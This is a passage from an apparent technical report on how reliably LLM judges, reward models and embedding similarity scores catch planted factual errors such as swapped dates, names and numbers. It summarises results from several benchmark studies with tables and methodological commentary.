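A grader used to choose between two drafts of the same text needs consistency. If it is used to pass every answer that scores at least 7 out of 10, it needs a high AUC, which a good result on minimal pairs doesn't guarantee.

BARTScore correctly ranked 93% to 97% of the pairs with a wrong entity, but only about 85% of those with a wrong time, duration or place. The other three most consistent tools also did worse on times and places than on entities. An average over all error types would hide this weakness, which matters for tests that swap dates.

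### The FBI study of 2024

Doddapaneni and colleagues call their test of LLM judges FBI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote long answers to 500 prompts, then altered them following instructions for 22 kinds of fault. Students checked each altered answer. Of the 2,400 in the final set, 1,884 contain a fault that should lower the score. The other 516 contain harmless changes and are mainly useful as controls. Of the faults, 483 are factual, including 87 swapped entities (such as Poland for London) and 74 wrong numbers (such as 1887 for 1987).

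The definition of a miss depended on the set-up. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time, a miss meant that the altered answer got the same score as the original. When it compared the two answers, a miss meant that it failed to choose the original in both orders. When it had the original as a reference answer, a miss meant that it gave the altered answer a full 10 out of 10. Some prompts also named an "axis", the quality to assess (for factual questions, whether the answer contained made-up content), and some added a rubric or rules.

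| Set-up for GPT-4-Turbo | Factual errors missed | Entity swaps missed | Number errors missed | Harmless changes penalised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt with explanation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.585 |
| One answer, axis and rubric | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.605 |
| Pair, verdict only | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.705 |
| Pair, axis and rules | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.650 |
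| One answer with a reference | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.760 |

The last column combines the published rates for factual errors and harmless changes. It is approximate because the harmless changes come from every kind of task, not just factual questions.

When GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers, adding an axis and a rubric to the prompt raised its miss rate from 0.54 to 0.76 but cut its false-alarm rate from 0.29 to 0.03, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded from the misses that simple prompts work better than detailed ones for this task, but the controls don't support that. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4-Turbo changed its scores less often, whether or not a change was warranted. The scale may be partly responsible, because the rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to deduct for one wrong date. A scale from 1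 to 5 helped slightly. Among the pairwise prompts, the one with the fewest misses also does worse than the verdict-only prompt once false alarms are counted.

The appendix breaks down the 476 usable pairwise results on factual errors from the setup with an axis and rules. GPT-4-Turbo chose the original in both orders 278 times, rated the two answers equally good 68 times, and changed its verdict with the order 128 times. It chose the altered answer in both orders only twice, and never on entity swaps or number errors. If the judge had reliably treated the false facts as true, it would have chosen the false answers consistently, so most of the misses look like a failure to detect the difference.

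The judge missed number errors more often than entity swaps under all ten prompts that did not include a reference. With so few items, the gap under any one prompt could be chance, and the ten results are not independent because the prompts share the same items. Reading the judge's explanations as well as its scores would have lowered the miss rate under the plain prompt only from 0.54 to 0.50.

The miss rate of 0.11 with a reference depends on which edits are included and what counts as a miss. Of the 53 altered answers that got full marks, 36 had lost a fact but contained nothing false. Without the lost-fact category, the miss rate is 17 out of 414, or 4%. The 0.11 figure also treats any deduction as a catch, even a single point for style. Of the 74 answers with a wrong number, six got a 10 and another 21 got a 9. If a 9 counts as a pass, the miss rate for wrong numbers rises from 8% to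 36%.

This definition can make a poor grader look nearly perfect. With a reference, Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.56, far below GPT-4-Turbo's 0.76, because it marked down most answers whether they were true or false. Without a reference, it missed 385 (87%) of the 443 factual errors that had a recorded result.

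### Smaller errors, and one answer against two

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* that language-model judges of the time caught large errors far more often than small ones. They tested this in Korean with a set called KUDGE. A human annotator put false information into answers that people had rated highly, changing a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Three reviewers checked the changes, and the team kept only the 54 answers that all three recognised as false. The researchers read the judges' feedback to see whether it identified the error, rather than comparing scores.

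| Size of the change | Answers | Named by GPT-4o | Named by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

One catch in 34 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and the seven paragraph changes are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the result for single words is far worse than GPT-4-Turbo's results on entity swaps and number errors in FBI, where it caught at least a fifth under every prompt. Part of the gap comes from the stricter measure used here, which gives no credit to a judge that lowers its score without explaining why. The judges may also have been less familiar with the topics, which were mostly about Korean culture.

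When Son and colleagues showed the judges the original and the corrupted answer together, GPT-4o picked the original in 36 of the 54 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37. The number of errors they named correctly rose from 9 each to 26 for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude. But GPT-4o also gave invented reasons for preferring one answer in 13 cases and Claude in 16, so pairwise accuracy alone would overstate how often they identified the error.

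Giving a grader a second answer for comparison doesn't always help it find the false one. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) took 1,001 answers from Reddit's science forum r/AskScience and made each one false by negating a statement or replacing a term, for example "your DNA" with "your RNA". GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged a single answer and 60% when it had to say which of two answers was false. Across the nine models tested, accuracy fell for six and rose for three. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, also fell, from 0.67 to 0.53. But F1 is unreliable for this comparison, because Gemma-3-12B's fell from 0.63 to 0.48 even though its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

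The drop for GPT-4o is odd because a pair contains strictly more information than a single answer. Suppose a judge forms a separate, noisy impression of each answer and picks the one that seems less true. In the standard signal-detection model, an accuracy of p on single answers corresponds to a sensitivity d′ = 2z(p), where z converts a probability into standard deviations. The expected accuracy on pairs is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts back. An accuracy of 67% on single answers gives d′ = 0.88 and an expected 73% on pairs, but GPT-4o achieved only 60%.

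A preference for one position is a likely cause. On pairs, GPT-4o's average precision was 0.73 and its average recall 0.59, a gap that arises when a judge names the same position most of the time. Running each pair in both orders would show whether this is the cause. The wording of the task may also explain why pairs helped in the two earlier studies. Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a single answer contained a factual error, whereas the earlier judges mostly gave an overall score. If the prompt already tells the judge to look for an error, a second answer helps less.

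### Newer judges

Later models catch far more errors. Li and colleagues tested seven judges released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,092 exam and quiz questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a false answer to set beside the correct one. A quarter of the false answers contained an invented fact, and the rest had reversed logic, an overstatement or a missing qualification. On most kinds of error, most judges were right more than 90% of the time. At least one judge erred on 245 of the pairs, or 12%.

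That count understates the problem because it used only the order in which the correct answer came first. A judge that favours the first answer would get those pairs right without noticing the error. Invented facts accounted for 152 of the 245 pairs, so at least one judge missed 29% of the invented facts, compared with 3% of the logical reversals.

Li and colleagues then looked more closely at the 245 hard pairs. Because they had picked these pairs using the judges' mistakes, they also had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a separate hard set of 139 pairs, 39 of which contain an invented fact.

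| Judge | Invented facts caught, hard pairs | Right in both orders, all hard pairs | Invented facts caught, separate hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 63% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 35% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 15% | 27% |

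These results are for deliberately difficult items. As a share of all 523 invented facts, the misses in the first column come to at least 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-4o-mini. The strict rule lowers the weaker judges' scores most, and GPT-4o's score of 25% on the hard pairs is what random guessing would produce.

A grader's miss rate can also depend on the type of error and on which model wrote the false answers. The judges that were best at catching invented facts tended to be worst at noticing missing qualifications, with a rank correlation of −0.86 across the seven judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the false answers instead of GPT-4o, some catch rates fell by as much as 40 percentage points, although the judges' ranking on invented facts stayed much the same. A tester can therefore compare graders on the same set of edits, but shouldn't compare miss rates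 from different sets.

### Counting a catch only for the right reason

Suppose an edit changes Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Kraków. A grader might mark the sentence down for omitting her second Nobel Prize without noticing that the city is wrong. This would usually count as a catch. Scoring by reason counts a catch only if the grader names the planted error.

The simplest way to measure whether a grader notices an error is to make it choose from a fixed list of reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests graders on citations of technical standards that are no longer in force. In each complaint, the grader must name a document and give a reason such as "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error". A fault counts as caught only if the grader names the cited document and says that it was replaced. A reply that the program can't read counts as a miss if the answer has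 a fault and as a false alarm if the answer is correct.

The stricter rule, which counts only complaints that the cited document is out of date, barely changed the catch rates of the strongest judges. Given the text of both standards, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43 of 48 under either rule, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 38 to 37. The rule made more difference on correct answers, which cited the current standard. Gemini complained about 22 of those 48 answers but never said that the cited document was out of date. Its balanced accuracy is 0.72 if every complaint counts and 0.95 under the stricter rule. Each question used the old document's title, which may have provoked these complaints.

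The study also includes a control that works well for dates. It keeps the faulty answer word for word but changes the date in the question to one when the old document was still in force, so the answer becomes correct. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old document whatever the date, so it would have looked excellent if judged only by the errors it caught.

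When the grader explains itself in free text, someone has to decide whether the explanation identifies the fault. Li and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for this and checked it against a human on 120 explanations. The two agreed on 110. In the other ten, the model rejected an explanation that the human accepted, so the published rates are probably a little low. Each rate is the share of verdicts that were correct multiplied by the share of correct verdicts that came with a valid reason. For GPT-4o-mini on the hard pairs, 75% of the sampled correct verdicts came with a valid reason, but it was right so seldom that only 20% of all items had both a correct verdict and a valid reason, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

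Localisation is a still stricter test, because the grader must mark the words that are wrong. Wang and colleagues count the characters that the marked passage shares with the true error, divide by the number of characters that the two cover together, and require a result of at least 0.5. If the error is "Kraków", marking "in Kraków" passes (6 ÷ 9 = 0.67) but marking "born in Kraków" fails (6 ÷ 14 = 0.43). A tester who cares only whether the grader noticed the city should use a looser rule. Under the 0.5 rule, GPT-4o located 66% of negated statements and 47% of replaced terms. But most wrong guesses by the open models were far from the error, so the strict boundary explains only a small part of the failures.

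### How wrong a number has to be

When the error is a wrong number, the tester must also decide how far off it has to be before a grader that accepts it has made a mistake. Haas and colleagues faced this problem when they cleaned up the SimpleQA quiz. They had a grader mark each answer ten times with high randomness, then read the answers on which its marks varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model had answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

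The old grading prompt required an answer to be correct "to the last significant figure" of the reference. That rule is ambiguous when the reference is 200 and the answer is 180. The answer is correct if 200 has one significant figure, since 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if it has three. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with acceptable ranges. They had already discarded numeric questions for which other sources disagreed with the reference by more than 5%. A 5% margin around 200 (190 to 210) excludes 180, while a 10% margin includes it. The tester should therefore set the range before making the edit and choose a false number clearly outside it.

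Percentage margins make no sense for years. Five per cent of 1903 is 95 years, so a grader that applied that margin to the date of Curie's first Nobel Prize would accept anything from 1808 to 1998, including the planted 1911. Even FBI's example of a number error, which changes 1987 to 1887, is only 5.03% off. Dates need a rule about precision instead. Haas and colleagues corrected reference answers that gave a full date when the question asked only for a month and year, and others that were too vague. If a question asks only for the year, a grader should accept an answer changed from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, because it is still correct.

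## Grading from memory, with a reference answer and with a source text

How many planted errors a grader misses depends on what it can compare the text with. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo missed about half of the factual errors when given only an answer, and about a tenth when also given a correct reference answer. Experiments on newer models show how well graders detect errors from memory, and that a reference answer or source text can also cause mistakes.

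### From memory

HaluCheck, the set of about 42,000 pairs that Qiu and colleagues built, includes some 27,000 pairs of factual texts drawn from Wikipedia and existing question sets. To decide what to change, the team first checked which details models get wrong when they write descriptions themselves. Error rates were especially high for numbers and dates. The edits follow three patterns:

- Misattribution gives one person, organisation or place a detail that belongs to another.
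- Numerical deviation changes a number, date or ratio, by a little or a lot.
- Detail invention adds a plausible name, event or fact that doesn't exist.

The texts also come in three degrees of subtlety. In an obvious one, the Israeli music duo Red Axes, formed in 2010, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. In a moderate one, the Indian actress Tina Datta becomes Bangladeshi and joins season 13 of a reality show instead of season 16. In a subtle one, a song's date changes from 1941 to 1942 and its run from 29 weeks to 28. Each passage contains several changes, so these are not minimal pairs. A grader can classify a passage correctly by noticing any one of the changes, so it would probably catch fewer single edits.

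Fourteen models graded a sample in which half the texts were clean. They had no document to consult. For each text, a model had to answer that it contained an error, that it didn't, or that the model was uncertain, and to quote and correct any wrong words. The accuracy formula is:

(correct verdicts + 0.5 × "uncertain" verdicts) ÷ all texts

A model that always answers "uncertain" therefore scores 50%, the same as one that flags every text. We can remove the half points to find how often a model was right when it gave a definite verdict. This share is (a − 0.5u) ÷ (1 − u), where a is the accuracy and u is the share of "uncertain" verdicts. The table shows English results for eight of the models, with this calculation in the fourth column.

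| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict | Localisation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 9% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 16% | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 27% | 66% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 2% | 55% | 24% |

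GPT-5 Mini was less accurate overall than GPT-5.4 because it abstained on more than half the texts. When it did give a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4, presumably because it skipped the hardest cases. A tester who can pass uncertain cases to a person might reasonably prefer GPT-5 Mini.

The localisation score combines the share of planted errors that the model quoted with the share of its quotations that matched a planted error. False alarms on clean texts lower the score. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did noticeably worse at finding the wrong words than at classifying the text. When it located an error, it supplied the right fact 86% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4 and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B. The low rate for Llama suggests that it located errors more by guessing which details were doubtful than by recalling the correct facts.

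Averaged over the models, recall (with "uncertain" again worth half) was 87.5% on obvious texts, 76.7% on moderate ones and 81.6% on subtle ones. Subtle texts may have been easier than moderate ones because some also contain invented details, which gives the models more to notice. Recall averaged about 82%, but accuracy averaged only about 65%. Since half the texts were clean, the models must have scored about 48% on the clean half (2 × 65 − 82). Much of their apparent skill at catching errors therefore came from flagging texts whether or not they contained any. Qiu and colleagues break results down by type of error only for the records of AI agents, so HaluCheck doesn't show whether changed dates are harder to catch from memory than changed names.

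A separate set of 500 English passages describes things that don't exist, such as the lunar ceremonies of the Kingdom of Virell. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53% and GPT-5 Mini 97%, a gap due entirely to the half point given for answering "uncertain". Gemini gave that answer on 93% of the passages and flagged the rest, while GPT-5 Mini flagged about 93% and answered "uncertain" on the rest. Neither accepted any invented subject as real. An unfamiliar subject is a warning sign that is missing when a text about Marie Curie has a wrong year. However, the set contains no true passages about obscure subjects, so a grader that flags everything unfamiliar does well on it. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on this set and 54% on the texts about real subjects.

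Across the fourteen models, the accuracy of a model's own descriptions of Chinese topics correlated at 0.83 with its localisation score on the Chinese texts. Stronger models may simply be better at both tasks, but we would also expect this result if memory limits localisation. Google and OpenAI have since released successors to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so current graders may score higher. Newer models will still lack some information, such as this morning's news or a company's private files, because it isn't in their training data.

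### With a reference answer

A correct reference answer removes most of a grader's dependence on memory. Lee and colleagues measured this in part of their experiments with swapped references. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (largely "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Thirteen judges graded two one-sentence answers to each question, one true and one false.

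With the correct reference in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each rejected about 99% or more of the plausible false answers on all four question sets. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 74% on PopQA and 47% on SciQ, even though the researchers kept only false answers that it had marked wrong when asked directly. Since it had both the right answer and some relevant knowledge, its errors came from comparing two short texts. Filtering the answers this way also makes the test easier than ordinary use, where a judge may have to rely on the reference alone.

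The judges then graded the same two answers against a reference that stated the false fact, so the false answer should pass and the true one should fail. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost. The first number in each cell is for random replacements of the same type, and the second is for plausible ones.

| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
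| GPT-5 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 2.1 | 3.8 / −0.1 | 1.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 5.8 | 28.4 / 1.7 | 13.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 / 13.2 | 33.4 / 3.5 | 26.2 / 1.4 | 13.5 / 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 13.0 | 32.8 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 10.9 |

The largest losses come from absurd references, which a judge might reasonably suspect are data errors, although its instructions are to follow the reference. In practice, wrong references are usually outdated or slightly off, so the plausible replacements better indicate everyday risk. With those, GPT-4o still has a serious problem and most of the others have a modest one outside science.

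Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to judges relying on their own knowledge, but the detailed results show two different patterns. On SciQ with random references, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference and rejected 86% of the answers that were true but contradicted it. In effect, it passed an answer only when the reference and its memory agreed. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected just 23% of those true answers, so it was largely grading from memory even though it had the reference. Both patterns produce false alarms, but Qwen's also produces misses, because it accepts answers that contradict the reference.

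Several comparisons support the explanation from memory. When the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow an incorrect reference as long as it matched their own answer. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This last result is fairly reassuring for anyone with a recently updated answer key, since the judges followed the reference most readily on the facts most likely to need updating.

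Stronger knowledge can make a judge less likely to follow the reference, and greater model size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the loss on NQ-Open with random references was 23.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 30.4 for the 32-billion model and 24.2 for the 72-billion model.

Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. Explicitly telling it to judge by the reference alone reduced its loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random references and from 13.0 to 11.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason first reduced the losses with plausible references on all four question sets (from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA), but increased the losses with random references on three of the four (from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ).

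The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge. One question asked about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the enemy should be Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect. Training a model to reason can help more than prompting it to reason, as the two versions of Qwen-3-30B show, but it isn't reliable either. For the 4-billion-parameter version, such training reduced the loss on SciQ only from 44.3 to 40.0 points.

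### With a source text

A summary, or an answer built from retrieved documents, can be correct in many ways, so no single reference answer covers them all. The grader can use the source text instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of the source text by running the same graders with and without it.

A summary that gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków can be faithful to one source document and wrong according to another. A grader that sees only the summary has the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation it returns the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. When the correct verdict on a text differs between two sources, no rule that uses the text alone can be right for both. Memory helps only where the document agrees with what the grader learned in training. A grader that is shown the document can check the summary against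 it instead of relying on memory.

In one of their examples, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made far more difference than the choice of model, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores without a document are also far below the 85% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached on HaluCheck, but the two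 tests used different models and different kinds of facts. Wikipedia facts are often in a model's training data, while the details of a particular meeting or news report often aren't.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 43% to 15% of the supported claims. If balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795, that 15% rate means the judge still missed 26% to 30% of the unsupported claims, even with the evidence in its prompt.

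On one set of news summaries, giving Gemini the source article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. Adding the article cut false alarms to 31%, but Gemini also caught slightly fewer errors. A tester who counted only missed errors would have concluded that the article made grading worse.

#### Numbers that contradict the evidence

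In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims from fact-checking sites, each with its evidence, and made them false by changing the numbers. They also made true rewrites, which can serve as controls. Some edits replaced a number with a random one of the same length, such as 423,823 in place of 100,000. Judges with no worked examples in the prompt caught between 79% (GPT-4o-mini) and 97% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these random replacements.

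Subtler edits were harder to detect. One kind raised the number by 10% and wrote it in words, while its control wrote the original number in words. Another replaced the number with a range that excluded it, while its control used a range that included it. Combining the published rates gives a balanced accuracy for each kind of edit.

| Judge | Wrong number in words caught | Right number in words accepted | Balanced accuracy | Wrong range caught | Right range accepted | Balanced accuracy |
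|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 77% | 0.82 | 92% | 73% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 80% | 0.82 | 93% | 44% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 91% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 86% | 0.77 | 82% | 70% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 93% | 0.75 | 75% | 80% | 0.77 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest catch rate on ranges but the lowest balanced accuracy, because it rejected more than half of the correct ranges. Aarnes and Setty instead compare each catch rate with the share of unedited true claims that the judge accepted, and call the difference a gain or a drop in accuracy. By this method, a judge that rejected everything would show a large gain.

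Their largest drops are also weak evidence about swapped numbers. They come from replacing digits with "#" signs and from putting a minus sign in front of a percentage. With the digits replaced, no judge prompted without examples rejected more than 26% of the claims, but a claim with a hidden number is unverifiable, not clearly false. The minus-sign edit produced only 51 test claims.

#### Why comparison still fails

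The grader first has to find the relevant passage, and this gets harder as the source grows. On summaries of long documents, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the grader the document raised its accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Irrelevant material was a smaller problem. When they put the true source among up to ten unrelated documents, the share of errors the grader found fell by two to five percentage points.

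After finding the passage, the grader has to decide whether a difference matters. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two models and found one case where a claim said $330,000 and the evidence said $300,000. The model treated the discrepancy as minor and accepted the claim. The prompt hadn't specified a tolerance, so it is unclear whether this was a mistake, and edits of 10% will often be ambiguous in this way. When the prompt included examples of changed numbers, the same kind of gap counted as an error. With these examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on caught more of the wrong numbers written in words (87%, up from 83%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (63%, down from 72%).

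Graders also correct the text as they read it. The models often treated the minus sign as a stray hyphen and ignored it, and they filled in hidden digits from the evidence before checking the claim. This is sensible when trying to understand what the writer meant, but it can remove a planted error before the grader checks for it.

The models' reasoning was longer when they got a claim wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 877 tokens on claims it got wrong and 635 on those it got right. Aarnes and Setty suspect overthinking, but difficult claims could equally well cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong verdicts.

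### Which to choose

A reference answer suits questions with one right answer, and a source text suits tasks where many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues tested all four combinations of reference and source on both kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Shown to the judge | Short answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |
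| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For short answers, part of the reference's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to accept. The judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference than with the source (88% against 85%). For summaries, a reference written by a person helped no more than giving the judge no text, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. When a summary correctly mentions something the reference omits, the judge tends to flag it as unsupported. Given both texts, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences. The results held up in two further runs, but they come from one judge and one collection of texts for each kind of task.

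Anyone who tests swapped dates in short answers should give the grader the correct date and specify how exactly an answer must match it. Running a few correct answers that contradict common knowledge helps check whether the grader follows the reference. For summaries, the grader should see the source text but no model summary.

The source should also belong to the question being graded. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a document from a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per clean answer. If the source is long, the builder can give the judge only the sentences closest to each claim. In one test, such sentences made up 11% of the source and preserved 98% of the judge's recall, although false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per clean answer. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

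Grading from memory is a fallback for when there is no reference answer or source text. It works best for well-known facts and strong models, when the grader can answer "uncertain" and a person handles those cases. The results also depend on the exact input. The judge flagged 54% of the correct short answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Seeing the question may have led it to form its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so a tester should try both on control texts before relying on either.

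A grader without evidence is especially risky if another model will act on its complaints. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73% after it revised its answers using complaints from a Gemini judge that saw only the question and the answer, about the same as when it was simply told to revise (74%). When the judges could also see the source, accuracy was 78% after revision with Gemini's complaints, while Claude Haiku 4.5's complaints raised it by about 16 points.

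## Similarity scores and reward models

Some graders return a single number without an explanation, so a tester can only compare their scores on an original, an edited version and a control rewrite. The two main kinds are embedding models, which measure how similar two texts are, and reward models, which score an answer to a question.

### Embeddings and dilution

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it, called an encoder, learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. We can treat each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

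cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. To grade an answer, a developer computes its similarity to a reference answer or source text and accepts the answer if the score is above a pass mark. This grader measures only whether two texts agree, so it can't grade an answer from memory.

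A toy model shows why one wrong word may hardly affect the score. Suppose each word has a vector of length 1, the vectors of different words are perpendicular, and a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. Take a text of n different words and replace k of them with new ones.

1. The two texts share n − k words. Each shared word adds 1/n² to a · b, and all other combinations add zero, so a · b = (n − k)/n².
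2. Each average has length √n/n, or 1/√n, so |a| × |b| = 1/n.
3. Dividing gives a similarity of (n − k)/n.

When one word in a hundred is changed, the similarity is 0.99 because the other 99 are unchanged, whether the changed word is the birthplace in question or an unimportant adjective. When each occurrence of a repeated word is counted, the toy model gives the Kraków version of the Curie sentence 0.97 and the true control rewrite only 0.48.

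In real encoders, unlike in the toy, related words have similar arrows, which makes a swap harder to detect. If the arrows for Warsaw and Kraków have a similarity of 0.6, swapping one for the other in a 100-word text gives a similarity of 0.996 between the two versions. Arrows can also differ in length, so an encoder can give an important word more influence on the average. In most modern encoders, a word's arrow depends on the words around it, so one swap changes many arrows. The toy also ignores word order, so it would give "the tiger bites the snake" and "the snake bites the tiger" a similarity of exactly 1.

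Even so, the toy model correctly predicts the order of scores in an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026), which used SONAR, a sentence encoder, on a 44-word sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may not be available" reversed the meaning, but the similarity to the original was still 0.98. Changing it to "may very well be available" was harmless, but the similarity was 0.96. The toy model gives 0.99 for one inserted word and 0.98 for two, so the harmless edit again lowers the score more because it is longer. A single sentence can't show how often this happens.

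### Controlled edits to single sentences

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in 29 encoders, using 13,193 sentences. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule, and generates a new sentence from it. In each test, the encoder scores how similar the original is to this altered sentence and to a true paraphrase. It fails if the altered sentence scores at least as high.

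| Change | Example | Share of cases in which encoders failed |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | A big tiger becomes a small one | 31% |
| Negation added | "You need" becomes "you don't need" | 29% |
| Roles swapped | The tiger bites the snake instead of the reverse | 21% |
| Detail removed | The sentence no longer names what the tiger bites | 10% |
| Word replaced by a broader term | "Snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

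The encoders evidently represent word order to some degree, since they usually ranked sentences with swapped roles correctly. The low rates for removed details and broader terms are less informative, because the researchers kept only altered sentences that an automatic checker had labelled as contradictions with over 90% confidence, and most sentences with a missing detail don't contradict the original. Two people checked a sample of 200 and agreed that nearly all had changed in meaning.

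None of these changes swaps a date or name, and because the sentences are short, one word makes up a larger share of the text than it would in a paragraph. The encoders also did much better on a set whose paraphrases reused most of the original words than on one with freer paraphrases. To test whether an encoder responds to meaning, testers should therefore use control rewrites that share few words with the original.

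### FOF-Bench

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built a much larger test from longer texts. FOF-Bench has 83,263 triplets, each with an original, a near-copy with one planted error, and a rewrite meant to preserve every fact. The originals come from Wikipedia, two collections of research abstracts, short everyday stories and passages used for logic questions. A language model wrote the near-copies and the rewrites. In one near-copy, charged particles move outside a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one. Other edits change numbers, reverse causes and effects, or reorder events.

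The base encoder, F2LLM-v2-80M, gave the false near-copies a mean similarity of 0.9919 to their originals, compared with 0.8269 for the faithful rewrites. It scored the near-copy higher than the rewrite in 99.58% of the test triplets. A pass mark of 0.9 would therefore accept the average near-copy and reject the average rewrite.

The originals average 116 words, and the toy model predicts 115/116, or 0.991, for one changed word. The close match is a coincidence, because this encoder doesn't average word arrows. It reads the text in order and represents the whole text with the final token's arrow, which can reflect everything before it. Adeola chose this encoder because averaging might dilute a small change. The near-copies still scored very high, so dilution by averaging can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that developers train general encoders for tasks such as search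 and clustering, where two texts about particles near a metal surface should be close together whatever the metal.

#### What training changed

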